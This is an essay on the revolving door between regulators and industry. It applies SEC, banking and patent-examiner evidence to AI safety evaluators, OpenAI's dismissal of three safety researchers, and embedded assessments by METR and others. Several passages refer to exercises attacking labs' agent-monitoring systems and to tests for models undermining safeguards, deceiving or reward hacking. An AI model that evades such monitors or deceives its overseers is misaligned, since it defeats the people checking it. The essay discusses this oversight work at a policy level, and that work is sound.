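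A simple model shows when each theory should hold. Suppose an official is deciding how strictly to treat company A. Let $s$ be her strictness, and $s_0$ the strictness she would choose if she never expected to leave government. She has a probability $p$ of joining one of $n$ companies, all equally likely. Each extra unit of strictness demonstrates skill, which raises the salary that any of them would offer by $k$. But company A resents it and takes $f$ off its own offer. The expected gain from each unit is therefore $p(k - f/n)$. If she also dislikes departing from her own judgement, at a cost of $\frac{c}{2}(s - s_0)^2$, her best choice is

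$$s = s_0 + \frac{p}{c}\left(k - \frac{f}{n}\right).$$

She is too lenient if companies care only about favours ($k$ is zero), and stricter than she would otherwise be if they care only about skill ($f$ is zero). When both matter, the result can depend on the number of possible employers, $n$. If $f$ is five times $k$ and there are 50 possible employers, $f/n$ is only $0.1k$, so she gains more from being strict. With three, $f/n$ is about $1.7k$, so she gains more from being lenient.

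Researchers can't observe $k$ or $f$, but the two theories predict different behaviour:

| Comparison | If officials trade favours | If officials build and show skill |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who later join industry and those who stay | Leavers are more lenient | Leavers are stricter |
| One official's treatment of a future employer and of other firms | More lenient to the future employer | No more lenient to the future employer |
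| Departures to industry when enforcement is intense | Fewer | More |

The last row follows from why firms hire officials. Firms have little reason to hire them for favours during a crackdown, but that is when they most need officials' expertise.

Strict regulation isn't always good, either. Under the second theory, officials may prefer complicated rules because companies will then pay more for people who understand them.

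### Evidence from lawyers, bank regulators and patent examiners

Much of the debate concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC. Another 103 had joined private law firms, which may defend clients against the SEC, and 37 had left for other kinds of employer.

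The study measured strictness by the damages collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had won more than the others. The two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

The pattern of tougher enforcement was clearer among SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency, and so had the most use for the lawyers' contacts. deHaan and colleagues found that damages were 28% higher when a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile of this specialisation rather than the median. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

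The specialist firms may have hired the best lawyers, who would have won more anyway. deHaan and colleagues reply that the best lawyers should then have been tough whichever firm they joined, but specialist firms may be better at attracting them. Either way, the people who left had not been lenient on average. On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

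The study also covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg, of a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on enforcement staff inconclusive.

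Evidence on bank regulators favors the second theory. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 35,000 online CVs to follow people in and out of American banking agencies over 25 years. They compared these moves with each agency's most serious enforcement actions, by state and year. When enforcement was intense, more people joined the agencies and more left for private jobs, though departures rose less. If banks mainly hired officials as a reward for leniency, departures should have fallen.

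These are averages for whole agencies and states. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that a few officials could still have gone easy on particular banks while others were strict. They also cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which found that commissioners who later worked in the industry had voted more in its favour during their final year.

Regulators began leaving sooner, and the most educated left soonest, which is worrying for any agency that depends on scarce experts. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. If people left at a steady rate, annual departures rose from about 4% to about 14%.

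In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster found that financial firms became less risky, by several market and accounting measures, soon after hiring former regulators. This suggests that firms hired them for their expertise in managing risk, and that some of this expertise affected how the firms behaved. But firms that had already decided to be more careful might have hired former regulators for that reason.

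The best evidence for the first theory comes from *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), a study of patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Because each examiner deals with many firms and each firm with many examiners, Tabakovic and Wollmann could test whether examiners were unusually generous to their future employers, after accounting for each examiner's general generosity and the usual quality of each firm's applications.

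Patent examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, particularly when those firms were recruiting. Favouring a firm for its clear applications or familiar field would not explain why examiners were more generous during recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less, which suggests the patents were of lower quality.

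The difference between the SEC and the patent office may come from how visible the work is. An SEC lawyer argues against law firms that might later hire them, so those firms can see how good the lawyer is. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people check. Granting a doubtful patent pleases the applicant and is unlikely to embarrass the examiner.

### Testing AI models for a possible employer

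Testing a frontier model resembles both jobs in some ways. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw shows the skill that labs want, and the lab's own safety staff may be grateful. This part of the second theory probably applies to AI too.

But testers can also be lenient without anyone noticing. Getting a model to reveal its most dangerous abilities takes skill and persistence, so an evaluator who gives up after two days may report the same result as one who tests a safe model for two weeks. If an agency stops publishing its results, outsiders can't repeat the test and notice the difference, which makes the tester's job more like a patent examiner's.

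Leniency is even more tempting in AI because there are few employers. An SEC lawyer who annoys one law firm can apply to dozens of others, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and a researcher may want to work for just two or three of them. In the model above, that makes $n$ small, so each company's resentment matters more. The SEC and banking results are averages from industries with many more employers, so they are not good grounds for assuming that AI testers will be strict. Lucca and colleagues' finding about retention is a safer guide, because private demand for educated staff is at least as strong in AI.

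Researchers who were paid in company shares and still hold them have an incentive to favor their former employer, even if they don't plan to return. Suppose a researcher joins a government institute while holding $2 million of these shares. If a bad test result lowered the shares' value by 1%, the researcher would lose $20,000, about a tenth of a year's pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

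deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had previously worked at private firms and those who had not, but that test covered lawyers who had represented companies, not employees paid largely in one company's shares. It offers little reassurance about a new recruit from a lab. People who leave a lab very early are an exception. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to Mills.

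Even an official who has done nothing wrong can attract suspicion. Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser at the White House (Rozenshtein and Ball, *Scaling Laws*, 2025) and later joined OpenAI. In July 2026 he said that the administration would end up discouraging the use of Chinese models by making it legally risky. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, questioned whether Ball was promoting rules that would benefit his new employer (Axios, *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026). Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy. A safety institute whose findings met the same suspicion would have trouble persuading anyone to act on them.

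### Selling shares, standing aside and waiting

Selling the shares is the most direct remedy for a conflict of interest over them. US law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, and it can let them defer the tax when they have to sell. But shares in a private company may be hard to sell, and a researcher who sells early gives up any later rise in their value, which could be a bigger loss than the cut in salary. An institute could reduce that loss by giving recruits a fixed period to sell and keeping them off tests of that company until they have.

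Recusal, or standing aside from particular decisions, has no downside for the official but can deprive a small institute of expertise it needs. Christiano's recusal at the American centre is sensible, because he has a continuing role at OpenAI. But a rule requiring permanent recusal from decisions about all former employers would waste much of what recruits know. Under that rule Burns, as director, would have had to stay out of decisions about both OpenAI and Anthropic. A better rule would let former employees explain how a lab works and suggest tests, while someone else decides whether its model has passed.

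Officials in the United States must also recuse themselves from matters involving a company once they start negotiating for a job there. The patent study suggests that this rule applies too late, because examiners were generous to firms before joining them and to some firms they never joined. But testers cannot recuse themselves from every company that might one day hire them, because no one would be left to do the tests.

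Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave an agency. The SEC's rule let Robert Khuzami, its former head of enforcement, join the law firm Kirkland & Ellis but barred him from appearing before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year. He could still advise his colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO, the watchdog group that Smallberg worked for, points out. This kind of rule limits how former officials use their contacts but does not stop them from teaching a new employer how to run better tests.

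A ban on joining any lab for a year would do more to discourage favours, but it would be much more expensive. A researcher who planned to spend two years in government would go three years without lab pay, raising the financial sacrifice by about half. deHaan and colleagues warn that ending moves between the SEC and industry would force the agency to pay more or make it harder to attract the best lawyers. An institute that already pays a fraction of what the labs do would probably lose many of the recruits it most wants. The ban would also slow the spread of safety know-how back to the labs, much as a noncompete clause does.

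Checking the tests deters fewer recruits than restricting the testers. An institute could have a second team repeat part of an evaluation without seeing the first team's result, or ask another government's institute to do it. It could also publish its methods and findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Testers would then risk public embarrassment if they went easy on a possible employer, and would be more likely to impress all possible employers if they found what others had missed. The extra work requires more qualified people, which is difficult for a centre that can afford about 43.

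## Outside evaluators and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed

A government institute that recruits from the labs takes on its recruits' conflicts of interest and has to replace those who leave. Outside evaluators can avoid some of these problems because their staff can spend weeks inside a company, learn how it tests its models, and then return to their existing employer. How much they learn depends partly on how freely the company's staff can talk to them, which became a subject of dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

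### The dismissals

Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang came to OpenAI from UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni came from Apollo Research. Both organisations test models built by others. The three had already worked together while they had different employers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, had roughly 40 authors, including all three of them and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors. The group urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

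Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to investigate a security incident involving its AI agents, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI monitorable.

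The dismissals became public on October 1. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and later called this a "breach of trust". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations, but did not say what they were. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According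 to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three denied leaking concerns to the press about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. OpenAI seems to have given Korbak and Wang different reasons, which fits its account of separate violations but doesn't rule out a shared motive. The effect on the remaining staff may be the same either way. If employees know only that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact over sensitive information, and not exactly which rule was at issue, they may decide to tell every evaluator less to avoid breaking it themselves.

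Outside evaluators at a lab are in much the same position as the physicists who tried to build a laser from a circuit diagram. The evaluators can ask for documents, but they don't know which records exist or what the staff consider too obvious to mention. Korbak had worked at both OpenAI and a safety institute, so he probably knew what OpenAI had and what an outsider would need to see. By dismissing him, OpenAI lost a researcher and also deprived METR of someone who could tell it what to ask for.

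### What METR has learned inside the labs

METR's know-how comes partly from people who changed employers. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem while at OpenAI, later built the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center. That team became METR, a separate nonprofit, in December 2023.

METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave it little power over the labs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as informal pilots of an audit, or as research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs. METR also lacked the access a proper audit would have needed.

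By 2025 METR had access to much more. When Anthropic asked it to review a report on the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work, METR received the unredacted report and a draft internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It also got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. An internal review is especially useful to an outsider because it can show what the company's staff doubted before they settled on a public position.

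In 2026 METR began sending people into AI labs to attack the labs' defences. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

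These exercises show one way know-how could pass between rival labs without anyone leaving their job. Each company learned about weaknesses its own staff had missed, and METR learned how two companies monitor their agents. METR can't tell OpenAI how Anthropic's monitors work, but a tester who has seen one kind of attack succeed will presumably think of trying something similar elsewhere.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

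Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

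METR's team still has difficulty passing on what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help a rival do the same.

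METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't check all of its reasons. These reports show that such an assessment can be done, but a safety institute that wanted to make the same one would still need its own access or someone who had been on METR's team.

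*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

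The point about authority is hard to answer because Anthropic offered the access voluntarily. The ties are a conflict of interest, but they probably also help METR learn, much as old colleagues helped the laser builders. An evaluator with no friends in the industry would look more independent but might find it harder to learn what the staff really think. METR could get some of both the independence and the insight by having people with close ties gather evidence and others interpret it.

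### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic made its commitment. OpenAI was already facing criticism over outside scrutiny. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation by METR and Redwood and allowed them data from only one week. Later in September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, one of which is to give the company time to fix problems before publishing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

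OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Terms |
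|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch problems such as deception and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; takes no payment |

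METR's inclusion is good news for the three dismissed researchers, who had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR. Their fear that evaluators would get much more limited access has more basis. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can read the private reasoning of several models and ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, can request redactions, and bars it from publishing results about models the company uses only internally.

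Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least see where the gaps are. Its unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which now includes Paul Christiano.

The limits on conversation probably matter more for know-how than the limits on documents. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction on publishing is defensible because it stops casual remarks from becoming published findings. The restriction on contact is harder to justify, since visitors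 often learn from unexpected conversations.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back.

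Korbak is in a dispute with the company, but the laser studies support him on this point. An assessor with a fixed list of topics and contacts will struggle to learn about anything nobody thought to list. OpenAI dismissed a former Apollo researcher who had an employee's access, and six weeks later it agreed to admit six Apollo researchers with less access.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published what they found. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's reason for the exchange: "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone."

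This kind of exchange spreads ideas for tests. A company whose model behaves badly in a rival's scenario can add that scenario to its own tests, and its staff may learn that they had been testing for the wrong problems. The exchange doesn't reveal how either company trained its models. Each company controlled access to its own models and chose what to publish. Confidentiality was not much of an obstacle, because customers could already use the models.

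Antitrust law becomes a bigger obstacle if rivals want to act together on what they find. It restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and exchanging plans or prices can count as evidence of such an agreement. Publishing test results carries little risk. But if two labs found the same dangerous flaw and agreed to delay their next models until both had fixed it, that would be an agreement between competitors to hold back a product, even though the delay might protect the public. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, lists this legal risk among the things that stop companies from restraining themselves together.

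An outside evaluator can help here because it can study both labs without showing either one the other's secrets. But if an evaluator such as METR told OpenAI when Anthropic planned to release a model, it would be passing on information that competitors are not supposed to share.

### Compulsory auditors and government evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms themselves. The White House now expects other companies to make their own arrangements. In an accord signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31.

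How much know-how this will transfer depends on what the companies let the auditors see. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety team and a written policy could work from documents and would learn very little, while one with the access METR has at Anthropic would learn a great deal. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check. The accord is voluntary, and it does not by itself change antitrust law or release auditors from confidentiality agreements.

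Six companies will also be looking for auditors at the same time, and few people can do the work well. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If several companies use the same few evaluators, those evaluators will soon know more about how labs differ than anyone who works at a single lab. But they may not have enough staff. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which lets it hire, but people take years to gain the experience it needs, and it has to compete with the labs it evaluates for those who already have it.

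A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would replace some of this negotiation with a legal duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Companies could not send these evaluators away after an unwelcome finding. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and the draft is closer to that model than his company's arrangement with METR is. Antitrust law would also be less of a problem, since a regulator can impose the same requirement on every company without any agreement among them. Much of the knowledge would still stay inside government, because federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

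Finding the evaluators would be the harder problem. The American centre is already short of money for staff, and the obvious people to recruit are the companies' own employees. The system would probably have to start by hiring some of those employees, even though it is designed to move knowledge without moving people.

### Whether to leave or stay

On the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio published one of his own, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work and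 that it now lacks "time, and people like you", so he is openly recruiting for it.

A researcher from a frontier lab would probably bring LawZero some knowledge it lacks, such as experience of very large training runs and of how current safety methods fail. Some of that knowledge would stay useful. But much of what the researcher knew about the lab's latest models would be confidential and, as in the invented staffing example, soon out of date. LawZero would therefore gain more from people whose judgement is useful on any model than from people who mainly know one lab's recent work.

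Bengio concedes much of the case for staying at a lab. People inside the labs, he writes, "have access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". They can keep their knowledge current without effort and use it on the models that matter most.

Another common reply is that somebody worse will take the job. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel this way about their companies' place in the race. They believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The argument has some force for know-how, because a replacement can be just as skilled without knowing why the previous team rejected an alternative, as OpenAI may have found after its earlier safety departures. It is weaker when a company doesn't let its safety staff use what they know, as seems to have happened to the Superalignment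 team.

Embedded evaluation gives some people a newer reason to stay. METR's team at Anthropic can read files without help, but it also needs employees who will point out what is missing from them. If everyone who worried about safety left, the evaluators would have fewer people to ask. Bengio could reply that insiders often do less with their knowledge than this suggests. He quotes Jacob Coxon on an atmosphere at Anthropic of "almost resignation", in which people keep to their own work and try to make it safe. Someone who notices a problem but tells nobody passes on no know-how. OpenAI's dismissals may also make people less willing to speak up.

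Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction from the one Bengio recommends. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote reports on whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says his new job was to help design Claude's character and its "constitution", a written account of how the model should behave.

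Anthropic could have learned Carlsmith's views from his team's reports at Open Philanthropy, which the team had tried to write so that a thoughtful reader who distrusted them could follow the argument and say where it went wrong. But Anthropic could not get his judgement from a report on each new case that came up while it was drafting rules. Carlsmith also had to be inside the lab to learn how a model behaves after training on a draft. A researcher who joins a lab can therefore acquire safety know-how as well as supply it, though other organisations benefit only if that person later publishes, advises or leaves.

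Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He argues that the public will not support limits on AI while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies", and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. METR could already review a lab's safety claims, but Benton should be able to add to its knowledge by telling colleagues how a lab's safety team really works, including what it tends to leave out of its reports.

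His choice also weakens the objection that researchers' knowledge becomes outdated after they leave a lab. When Benton resigned, Anthropic had not yet promised METR employee-like access. Now that METR's staff work inside the company, a former lab researcher at METR can keep up with at least some of what the labs are doing. However, Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, so a recruit who had kept Anthropic shares would have to sell them or work on other labs. OpenAI has its own protocols on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. If either company withdrew METR's access, the recruits' knowledge would start to become outdated.

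If only know-how mattered, I think the best reason to leave a lab would be to join an evaluator that still has access to the labs, and the best reason to stay would be to answer that evaluator's questions. Moving to an organisation without access makes more sense for people whose skills will stay useful. But Bengio's appeal rests mainly on the moral claim that people should not help build something that could cause a catastrophe. A researcher who accepts that claim has a reason to leave even if everything they know will be out of date in a year.
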